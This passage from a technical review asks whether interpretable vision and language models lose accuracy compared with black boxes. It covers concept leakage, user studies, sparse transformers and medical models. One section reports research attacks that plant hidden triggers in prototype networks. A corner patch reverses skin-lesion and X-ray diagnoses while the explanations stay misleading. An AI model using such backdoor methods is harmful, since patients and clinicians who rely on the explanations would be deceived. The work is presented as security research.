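where the product runs over the triples and s(k) is the importance of triple k. Suppose there are two equally important triples, each with s = 0.5. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the other gives 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.60 for "yes" and about 0.24 for "no", so the system answers "yes" with a probability of about 71 percent.

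This design can in principle handle any task that the original system can, and Yamaguchi reports that it was more accurate than a simpler concept version on various tasks. It was less accurate than the same systems when they could see the image while answering. This loss is expected given the information limit on concept bottlenecks, because an answer cannot use a visual detail that no triple mentions. The language model that interprets each triple is also still opaque.

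### Constrained networks that transfer

The B-cos version of CLIP is a harder test because the constraint applies to every layer of the image encoder. Arya and colleagues started from the ResNet-50 CLIP and trained the converted network to reproduce the original's image vectors. They trained one version on ImageNet photographs and another on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images, and neither needed category labels. They kept CLIP's ordinary text encoder, so the explanations cover only how the model processes the image, not the caption.

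The table gives zero-shot scores in percent. The average in the first row covers the 22 tests that Arya and colleagues classify as natural images.

| Test | Original CLIP | B-cos, ImageNet photographs | B-cos, web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, natural images | 51 | 45 | 44 |
| ImageNet | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Pet breeds | 86 | 83 | 80 |
| Flower species | 66 | 58 | 56 |
| Car models | 54 | 37 | 35 |
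| Traffic signs | 35 | 21 | 32 |
| House numbers | 30 | 11 | 13 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 41 | 36 | 41 |

A network with a constraint in every layer can recognise categories it never trained on, though it lost five to seven points on average. The 59 percent on ImageNet slightly overstates this ability, because that version was trained on ImageNet's training photographs, without their labels.

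Some of the loss probably comes from the images that Arya and colleagues used for the conversion. They trained the converted networks on a tiny fraction of the images used to train CLIP. The version trained on web images came close to CLIP on traffic signs and matched it on satellite images, while the ImageNet version did worse on both. Measuring how much the B-cos constraint itself lowers performance would require training an ordinary ResNet-50 to imitate CLIP on the same images, a control that Arya and colleagues do not report.

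They tested a B-cos network with much narrower training, on ImageNet's labels alone, and added a single linear layer to translate its features into CLIP's space. It scored 52 percent on ImageNet, but 7 percent on flower species and 2 percent on car models. It was also a B-cos ResNet-50, so the B-cos constraint alone cannot explain its poor transfer. Useful earlier training still helps after conversion. A B-cos ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached 72.7 percent on ImageNet, while one that started from weights trained with DINO, a method for learning from images without labels, reached 77.0 percent.

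The explanations transfer less well. A user can type any caption and get a map of the pixels that make the photograph similar to it, but a map of the similarity score the network uses spreads over much of the picture. Arya and colleagues got sharp maps by explaining a different quantity, which depends mainly on the image regions most similar to the caption.

CRATE, the transformer whose layers are derived from a mathematical objective, learned its image features without relying on a black-box model. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) compares it with ordinary vision transformers (ViT) that had the same training on ImageNet-21K. After each network was trained further on five datasets, the paper reports these accuracies in percent.

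| Dataset | CRATE-Small (14 million weights) | ViT-Tiny (10 million) | CRATE-Base (39 million) | ViT-Base (103 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.2 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| Flower species | 92.2 | 92.1 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
| Pet breeds | 86.4 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 91.8 |

ImageNet overlaps heavily with the data the networks had already been trained on, so the other four datasets are better tests of transfer. The two smaller networks perform almost equally on them. CRATE-Base trails ViT-Base by 0.8 to 2.8 points and has well under half as many weights. These gaps are small in points, but on flowers CRATE-Base makes more than six times as many mistakes as ViT-Base.

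The later version, CRATE-α, did better. Yang and colleagues report that a base-size model reached 90.6 percent on CIFAR-100, 99.3 on flowers and 92.7 on pets, about the level of ViT-Base. The two teams used different training methods and patch sizes, so the comparison is rough. Fine-tuning is also an easier test than zero-shot classification, because it adjusts the network to each new dataset.

Yang and colleagues also tested zero-shot classification, training CRATE-α as a CLIP-style image encoder with an ordinary, frozen text encoder. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 61 percent for the base model to 70 percent for the large and 72.3 percent for the huge, which has 527 million weights. They found that an ordinary transformer of the huge size did better, though they changed parts of the training recipe for it. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which was trained on different data, scored 77.2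 percent in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, so a gap of around five points is plausible.

CRATE also outlined objects better than an ordinary transformer in the 2023 comparison. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well attention maps overlapped with the true outlines, CRATE-Base scored 23.6 and ViT-Base scored 19.2. Giving a small ordinary transformer CRATE's attention step raised its score from 14.1 to 22.0. But a base-size ordinary transformer trained with DINO scored 27.3, so the better training method improved the score more than CRATE's white-box design did.

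CRATE's design also works for language, although the model has to be trained from scratch rather than reusing the image weights. A CRATE-α language model with 120 million weights reached a perplexity of about 23 on web text, compared with 17 for a version of GPT-2 with 124 million. Yang and colleagues stopped training the CRATE-α model at 55 percent of the planned length, so the final gap may be smaller.

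### One language model for many tasks

Steerling-8B is the clearest counterexample to the claim that an interpretable model can do only one task. It answers exam questions, solves school mathematics problems and writes text, all with one set of weights and one library of concepts. However, its average score is about 11 percent below that of ordinary models of similar size.

Steerling-8B's concepts also remain available when a user changes its behaviour with examples in the prompt. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes an experiment in which examples that favoured action made the model's answers to health questions more overconfident. The researchers then measured which named concepts' contributions had changed most. These were mostly broad concepts about procedures and general reasoning, not medical ones. The task didn't require a new list of concepts,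 but the explanation was less specific than a doctor would want.

Steerling-8B's breadth comes mainly from its ordinary transformer layers, which nobody can interpret. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows these layers before the concept scores. Guide Labs trained them together with the concepts, whereas Z-CBM uses a ready-made black box as its backbone. Still, we cannot tell from the concept scores why what the network learned from one subject helps it with another. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have a constraint in every layer, but OpenAI trained them only on Python code.

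### How much of the argument survives

Interpretable models are not confined to single tasks. Z-CBM, B-cos CLIP and Steerling-8B all handle tasks they were not specifically trained for, and Z-CBM does so with almost no loss of accuracy. Z-CBM also improves whenever its backbone does, so models of this kind need not fall further behind black-box models.

The evidence better supports a narrower argument, that the interpretable models that handle the widest range of tasks get most of that range from opaque layers or from imitating a black box. CRATE is the main exception, though it still trails ordinary transformers at larger sizes. This supports the view of Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues that interpretable models are left catching up, since an interpretable version usually can't be built until someone has trained a good general model. Adding a readable stage to that model can take little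 compute, but making all of its layers readable takes further training, and no one has shown that this works for a model with a range close to that of today's best.

The remaining gap depends heavily on the task. On zero-shot ImageNet classification, Google's CoCa reached 86.3 percent in 2022. Z-CBM's best score is 2.9 points lower, CRATE-α's is 14 lower, and the score of the B-cos CLIP trained on web images is 34 lower. Most of the B-cos model's gap has little to do with interpretability, because the small CLIP it started from was already 26 points behind CoCa.

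The gap is much wider in language. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored 46.4 percent on MMLU, slightly above GPT-3's score in 2020. The best general models now score above 90, at least 44 points higher. Llama 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 65.4, so a small black-box model also trails the best ones by more than half that much. The concept module probably accounts for only part of the 19 points between Steerling-8B and Llama 3. MMLU also understates the difference in the range of tasks the models can do, because it only requires picking one of four answers.

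## User studies and audits: are the models that match black boxes interpretable?

Several interpretable models come within a point or two of the black boxes they started from. This is evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if people can use the concepts, prototypes or connections to follow the model's reasoning. Designers usually support their claims of interpretability with a few well-chosen examples. More systematic tests have found serious problems, especially in concept and prototype models, and later designs fix some of them.

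### Leakage in concept scores

A concept bottleneck model predicts from its concept scores alone, but it can do better than chance even when the correct concept labels carry no information about the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. A second network then used the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The correct concept labels were "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

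The extra information came from the decimals in the scores. A score between 0 and 1 depends on how closely an image resembles a four, and a nine probably resembles a four more than a zero does. The first network finished training before the second began, so leakage can occur even when the two are trained separately.

Joint training can make this problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues ran an experiment with artificial data in which the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1), while the concept model reached 0.999. The concept model's two scores must therefore have carried nearly all the information about the third fact.

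Rounding each score to yes or no does not always solve the problem. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back to near 50 percent on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple data such as digits. In their tests, neither adding an unnamed concept to absorb the missing information nor removing the correlations between concepts kept the named concepts free of unrelated information.

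They do see one use for leakage. If decimal scores predict much better than rounded ones, the list of concepts probably needs work. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of leakage, one for extra information about the answer and one for extra information about other concepts.

### Random concepts, and a limit of five

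Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that concepts need not mean anything at all if there are enough of them. Suppose a backbone describes each photograph with d numbers, and each of k "concepts" is a random weighted sum of those numbers. A linear final layer on the random concepts can imitate any linear classifier on the original features, with an average squared error of at most

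λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Here w holds the weights of the original classifier, and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce the error to zero. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore not evidence that the concepts' names fit the images.

To address this, they propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per category. They recommend five, which is few enough for a user to check. The table shows accuracy in percent at five effective concepts. LaBo works only with CLIP backbones.

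| Concepts | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB-200, CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | CUB-200, ordinary ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 68.9 |
| Label-free CBM | 52.9 | 31.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| LaBo | 24.3 | 42.0 | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7 | 60.4 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

Limiting each category to five concepts changes the ranking. In Sammani and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, which had no such limit, LaBo was slightly ahead of Label-free CBM with the CLIP ResNet-50. With the limit, LaBo falls almost 29 points behind. VLG-CBM, which trains on concepts that an object detector found in the image, does best in every column. On CUB-200 with ResNet-18, it is only 0.9 points below the ordinary network's 76.7 percent.

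However, random concepts scored 68.9 percent in the same test, 15 points above Label-free CBM and only 7 below VLG-CBM. The backbone had presumably already learned to separate the species, so even random mixtures of its features were useful. Srivastava and colleagues say that the limit controls leakage, but it evidently does so less well on some backbones than on others. A five-concept score is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

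They also tested the common practice of explaining a prediction by its top few concepts. On CUB-200, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed the prediction for 81 percent of photographs with LaBo and 49 percent with Label-free CBM, both trained without a limit. With VLG-CBM, trained with a limit of five, the prediction changed for 0.12 percent. A short list of concepts from a model trained without a limit therefore often omits some that the prediction depended on.

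People only mildly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to those of Label-free CBM. Srivastava and colleagues showed each of 200 images to three online annotators and asked which model's explanation was more reasonable, on a scale where 3 was a tie and 5 strongly favoured VLG-CBM. The average was 3.33. The study did not test whether the explanations gave the model's real reasons, and an explanation can look reasonable without doing so.

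The automatic labels behind many of these models are another weak point. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red and tested whether three vision-language models, including CLIP, could rank them by redness. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. Barbiero and colleagues fixed the worst model, Moondream2, by matching each test image's internal features to reference images already sorted by redness. This gave a perfect ranking without any training, so the model had the information even though it gave poor answers when prompted directly. Redness is unusually easy to rank, though, and the same repair may be harder for a concept like "hooked bill".

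### Do corrections help?

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability before concluding that leakage destroys it. He calls leakage benign if the model's answers and concept scores are still accurate and its answers still improve as an expert corrects the scores. He points out that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either. To encourage benign leakage, he trains the model to answer well when every concept is set to its true value.

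Few users would correct every concept, especially in a model with hundreds of them. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote a few months later, shows that correcting only some can make the answer worse. Suppose the right output is 1, and the model wrongly marks a concept as absent, which adds 0. The model still outputs 1 because its residual channel has learned to compensate by adding 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, the output rises to 2.

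Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for benign leakage. The residual should hold the task information that the concepts lack, and the information about each named concept should stay in that concept's score. The new paper proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes as close as one likes to meeting the first. In its experiments, the original training method reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting a few. The paper proposes penalising any rise in error as corrections accumulate. Combined with the original method, this penalty made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller without lowering accuracy.

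### Prototypes that look alike to the network

Prototype models depend on people and the network agreeing about which image parts are similar. According to Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues were the first to challenge this assumption, in 2021. That team showed that slightly altered images and manipulated training data could break ProtoPNet's explanations. Even faint JPEG compression artefacts could change which parts the network treated as similar.

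A year later, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested such explanations on people in HIVE, a series of studies with nearly 1,000 participants. They compared ProtoPNet and a tree-shaped prototype model with BagNets and the post-hoc method GradCAM. The explanations encouraged people to trust predictions, including wrong ones, and did not help them enough to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. This is worse for prototype models than a small loss of accuracy, because catching mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Baniecki and Biecek attribute part of the problem to confirmation bias, since people who are shown two patches and told they match will usually find some resemblance.

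Their own attack replaced all the bird prototypes in ProtoViT with pieces of cars. They started from a model trained on CUB-200 and, for each prototype, searched a collection of car photographs for the patch whose backbone representation was most similar. They replaced the prototype with that representation and then fine-tuned the model. The attacker needs full access to the model and its data.

| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
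|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS | 87.2 | 85.7 |

The figures are percentage accuracy on CUB-200, averaged over five runs. The two larger models lost only 1.5 to 2.5 points. One of them recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because it matched the bird's eye to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Some matches had an obvious basis, such as a black wing and a black car door, but others made no sense to the researchers.

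The attack shows that high accuracy is almost no evidence that prototypes are meaningful, since the model works nearly as well with absurd ones. We therefore can't infer much about ProtoViT's interpretability from the fact that it matches its black box. The attack doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were wrong, and it is not a practical threat in this form, because nobody would accept a bird classifier that explains its predictions with headlights.

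The other attack is more worrying for medicine. Baniecki and Biecek fine-tuned PIP-Net, another prototype model, so that adding a small patch to the corner of an image reversed the model's diagnosis. In one version, the explanation stayed nearly the same and did not highlight the patch. In another, the model highlighted misleading evidence for the new diagnosis. With a ConvNeXt backbone, the misleading version changed 97 percent of diagnoses for skin lesions and 96 percent for bone X-rays. Accuracy on images without the patch fell by less than half a percentage point, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

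Like black boxes, PIP-Net is vulnerable to hidden triggers. Its explanations are supposed to expose such behaviour, so a user who relies on them could become more confident in a manipulated answer.

Some designs avoid part of this. The car attack doesn't apply to PIP-Net, which never copies its prototypes from a set of photographs, or to concept bottlenecks trained on labelled concepts. Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottlenecks for applications where security matters, but they knew of no attempts to plant a hidden trigger in one, so this advice is mostly untested. They also point to newer prototype models that tie prototypes to whole parts of an object or separate colour from other features. IsoPartFormer processes each part separately, but it still relies on its backbone to measure how similar parts are, so it could in principle make the same kind of mistake as ProtoViT.

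### How many concepts does Steerling-8B use?

Steerling-8B has over 33,000 named concepts, more than anyone could check. Barbiero and colleagues measured how many of them its predictions depend on. They estimated how small changes in the model's earlier activations affect its output, and how much of that effect the K most active named concepts account for. Their score ranges from 0, if those concepts account for all of the effect, to 1, if they account for none. It fell below 0.1 when K reached about 500, or 1.5 percent of the named concepts.

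Barbiero and colleagues see this as partly good news. They ran a similar test on the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, writes before answering, and the reasoning scored above 0.8. Steerling's named concepts are much more closely tied to its computation than Qwen2.5's written reasoning was to its own.

But the audit left out Steerling's 101,000 unnamed concepts, so it shows which named concepts matter most but not how much of a prediction they explain. Guide Labs reports that at most 32 named concepts contribute at each position in the text, which is hard to reconcile with the audit's figure of 500. The audit presumably measured the concept scores before that limit takes effect.

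Five hundred concepts are still too many for a person to follow. When Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active, the output depended only on those 16, but the model predicted text less well. They do not report how much worse it became, and they do not recommend the setting for practical use. So the version of Steerling-8B that performs close to its peers has explanations too long for a person to read.

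The names also have to fit their concepts. A language model rated them fairly well. Madsen and colleagues also ran a human study of the concept library, which examined how far annotators agreed and whether the words promoted by a concept belonged together. This study is a sensible check on the automatic ratings, but it can only show that people understand a label such as "ranked-choice ballot counting", not that the label explains why the model chose a particular word.

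### Reading a sparse transformer one weight at a time

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have small circuits for simple tasks, but researchers chose those tasks in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether single weights have a recognisable role across all the text a model sees.

The researchers set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places had in common, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a guess, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the function applied. A good description had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance this way, and restoring the weight everywhere else had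 to recover no more than 25 percent. The function also had to apply to at most half of the text.

The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
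| Pythia-70m, ordinary model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the strictest, because a weight had to pass on average across ten separate samples. The two story models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one had more than six times as many describable weights, which supports the claim that sparsity makes a network more readable. However, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable description.

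Published summaries of this work give a more favorable picture. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract for the study, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for ordinary ones. These figures match the single new sample.

About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe their figures as a lower bound. Their functions mostly depend on a word and its immediate neighbours, so they would miss, for instance, a weight that responds to people's names. Counting the zero weights, which need no explanation, would make most of the network "interpretable" only in a rather empty sense.

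One neuron in OpenAI's model, which responds to numbers, shows what the method can add. Some of its nine incoming weights respond to one-digit numbers, and others to numbers with two or three digits. Even for this neuron, the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. No people took part in the scoring. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the pass rates by up to 30 points, although the four models kept the same order.

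Drori, who trained the two story models, has also warned that weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful, meaning a neat circuit may not show how the whole network behaves. OpenAI's researchers partly addressed this concern by showing that their circuits are necessary for their tasks, but other parts of the network could still change how a circuit works.

### How readable are ordinary vision models?

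Black boxes also differ in how easy they are to interpret, which matters because most interpretable image models keep an ordinary backbone. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested the features of six vision transformers on people. Two had ordinary supervised training, and the other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, trained on broad data to serve as general-purpose backbones.

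The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to each network. This is a separate model that rewrites the network's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it was active, and an artificial image generated to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

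Colin and colleagues had good reason to design new tasks. Earlier studies asked people which of two images would activate a feature, and assumed that random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. But when Colin and colleagues replaced the most informative example images with nearly useless ones, people still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for one network and 54 percent for another. Adjusting for these higher baselines reversed the published ranking of the two networks.

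In the clicking task, where chance is 50, the supervised base-size transformer scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. People also agreed more about what the supervised network's features showed. They gave DINOv2 the highest confidence ratings, even though it had the lowest clicking score.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because they found no statistically significant correlation between the two. With only six networks, they could easily have missed a real trade-off, so this is weak evidence. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy on ImageNet and on outlining objects were all negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. Using ImageNet photographs both to extract the features and to choose which ones to test may also have favoured the supervised networks.

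The best predictor of readability was how tightly a feature's response was concentrated in one part of the image. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, and it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 while being one of the most capable networks in the study. Designers may be able to improve readability and capability together. But simply switching a prototype or concept model to a more accurate backbone could make the features below its readable stage harder to understand, even as its benchmark score rises.

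## Medical and industrial use: what happens outside the benchmarks

Some of the best evidence for accurate interpretable models is claimed to come from medicine. Three papers stand out, all co-written by Rudin. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) classifies lumps in mammograms (breast X-rays). *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) predicts which women will develop breast cancer. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) classifies recordings of brain activity and tests whether the model helps clinicians.

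All three used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The table includes 95 percent intervals.

| Task | Interpretable | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL, type of edge around a lump | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | +0.004 |
| IAIA-BL, malignant or benign | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | −0.03 |
| AsymMirai, cancer within one year | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | −0.05 |
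| AsymMirai, cancer within five years | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | −0.05 |
| EEG model, average over six patterns | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | +0.02 |
| EEG model, seizures only | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | +0.01 |

### The edges of breast lumps

Radiologists look at the edge of a lump, called its margin, to judge whether it might be cancer. A smooth margin is reassuring and a spiky one is not. IAIA-BL is a prototype network that follows the same order. It compares a lump with eleven stored examples of smooth, blurred and spiky margins, gives each margin type a score, and computes

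malignancy score = −16 × smooth − 10 × blurred + 6 × spiky.

A standard formula then turns this score into a probability.

The team first tried an ordinary ProtoPNet, which had high validation accuracy but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. In the finished model, 94 percent of the most strongly highlighted area lay within the lump, compared with 51 percent for ProtoPNet and 45 percent for a GradCAM map of the black-box VGG-16 network.

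IAIA-BL matched VGG-16 on margins but scored slightly lower on malignancy, which makes sense because it had to predict malignancy from three margin scores, while VGG-16 could use the whole image. But the test set had only 78 images, so a real difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The team also excluded 620 of its 1,136 lumps, mostly ones with an obscured margin, so the results apply to less than half of the lumps in its data.

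Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues did not test whether IAIA-BL helps radiologists. This matters because doctors recommend a biopsy for any lump with more than a 2 percent chance of being malignant, so a probability alone would seldom change their decision, and any benefit would have to come largely from the explanations.

Other work on prototypes for breast images is less encouraging. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ProtoPNet did not classify breast lumps well enough for clinical practice, and that its explanations were plausible for malignant lumps but not for benign ones. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, which used three-dimensional mammograms, two radiologists generally preferred the benign prototypes. They scored only five prototypes of each kind, so the disagreement between the two papers may be due to chance.

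### Comparing left with right

Mirai is a leading black-box model for predicting breast cancer up to five years ahead. Donnelly and colleagues found that when they mirrored images so that both breasts looked the same, Mirai predicted a low risk even for women with suspicious lumps. The model evidently relied heavily on differences between the two breasts.

AsymMirai uses only the differences between the left and right breasts. It keeps Mirai's backbone but removes the transformer that follows it. It compares the breasts location by location, finds the area with the largest difference in each of two views, and averages the two results. A doctor can see both areas marked on the mammogram.

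The two models share a backbone, so the difference between them is a fairly clean measure of the accuracy lost by simplifying the final stage. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women (16,314 for the one-year prediction), and a test that accounts for this found a significant difference at every horizon (P = 0.002 at one year and below 0.001 after that). Interpretability therefore clearly reduced AsymMirai's accuracy, though not by much.

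The paper also reports an AUC of 0.92 for three-year risk among 183 women for whom AsymMirai marked nearly the same place at successive screenings. This could help doctors decide when to trust the model. But the figure comes from a group of 549 women, only five of whom developed cancer, and the paper gives no Mirai score for the same women.

The marked areas exposed some mistakes, such as high scores caused by a breast implant or a badly positioned image, but they can't correct weaknesses in the backbone. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, and Mirai had a similar gap (0.69 and 0.77). Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to Mirai's training data, of which less than 4 percent came from African American patients. They did not test how AsymMirai affects radiologists' decisions.

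### Brain recordings, with and without help

Intensive-care staff use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, to detect seizures and similar patterns. Barnett, Guo and colleagues used 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at one Boston hospital, and 124 raters voted on the pattern in each. Their model compares a new recording with 45 prototypes, 15 of which represent cases halfway between two patterns.

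The interpretable model scored slightly higher than SPaRCNet, the black box, but it started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and used 50 seconds of each recording, while SPaRCNet used 10. The lead is also less certain than the narrow intervals suggest, because recordings from one patient tend to be alike. When the researchers resampled whole patients instead of single recordings, the interpretable model had the higher average AUC in only 77 percent of the samples. They call the lead statistically significant by both methods, but 77 percent is well short of the usual standard. It is safer to conclude that the prototypes did not reduce accuracy. At a second hospital, the model's AUC was 0.85.

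Eight people then classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, but no EEG experts. With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent, and every participant improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. The average time per recording also rose, from 25 to 32 seconds.

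This is a large improvement, but it may have little to do with interpretability. Participants saw a similar prototype beside a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each pattern. A black box could supply the same chart, and participants could have improved just by choosing the tallest bar. No group saw the chart without the prototype. One participant remarked that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg", which suggests the prototypes were not always useful. In the earlier HIVE studies, explanations led people to trust wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a comparison with black-box help is needed before attributing the improvement to the explanations.

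### When the hospital or the patients change

A medical model often has to work on patients unlike those it was trained on. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports C-index scores of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai on test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. The C-index is similar to AUC but accounts for when cancers appear. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a score of 0.63 among Mexican women. That drop is more than twice the gap between Mirai and AsymMirai, although the two differences are only roughly comparable.

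*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model designed for this problem. GPT-4 used passages from medical papers to write 150 questions for each type of image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy patch in the lung). For X-rays, a second language model extracted the answers from radiologists' reports, and small classifiers learned to answer the questions from the images. A linear layer combines the answers into a diagnosis. Training also pushes each weight towards the sign that a language model predicts, so that a finding typical of a disease counts towards that diagnosis.

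To test KnoBo, the researchers built ten datasets with a misleading clue. In one, all the training X-rays with a positive diagnosis came from one source and all the negative ones from another, and the test data reversed this. Other datasets used sex, age, race or skin colour in the same way. They also used ten ordinary datasets, split at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Familiar" means the clue still works as it did in training.

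| Model | X-rays, familiar | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, familiar | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fully trained | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear layer on a frozen transformer | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Transformer trained on the concepts, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
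| Bottleneck with a residual channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

Constraining a model can make it more accurate on changed data by preventing it from using a shortcut. Suppose 95 percent of the pneumonia X-rays in the training data come from hospital A and 95 percent of the healthy ones from hospital B, while visible signs in the lungs give the right diagnosis 80 percent of the time. A network that learns to recognise the hospital's scanner will be 95 percent accurate on similar data, but only 5 percent accurate if the pattern reverses. A model that can use only the lung signs will be 80 percent accurate in both cases.

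The residual channel in the fourth row, however, added information to the concepts, including the misleading clue, and the model did no better on reversed data than the linear layer on a frozen transformer.

KnoBo's advantage is real but easy to overstate. The reversed tests had two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50 percent, and KnoBo scored only 58.8 percent on X-rays. Its concept scores are probably still influenced by the clue, since accuracy fell by 31 points when the clue was reversed. A complete reversal is also much harsher than most changes a model would face when moved to a different hospital.

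Medical knowledge also produces much of the gain without a bottleneck. The transformer in the third row learned from the same concept labels as KnoBo but didn't have to predict from concept scores. It gained 38 points over the fully trained transformer on reversed X-rays, compared with KnoBo's 42, and about half as much as KnoBo on skin images. But it did considerably worse than KnoBo on ordinary X-rays, so the bottleneck seems to help maintain accuracy on normal data.

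On ordinary data, KnoBo scored 0.7 points below the best black box for X-rays and 6.2 points below it for skin images. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues attribute the larger gap to a shortage of skin images with written descriptions, which KnoBo needs to learn its concepts.

### More recent medical comparisons

A 2026 chest X-ray model also uses medical knowledge as a constraint. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, started from the fact that diseases cause findings, not the other way round. Their model, XpertCausal, gives the probability of a finding as

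P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π (1 − η),

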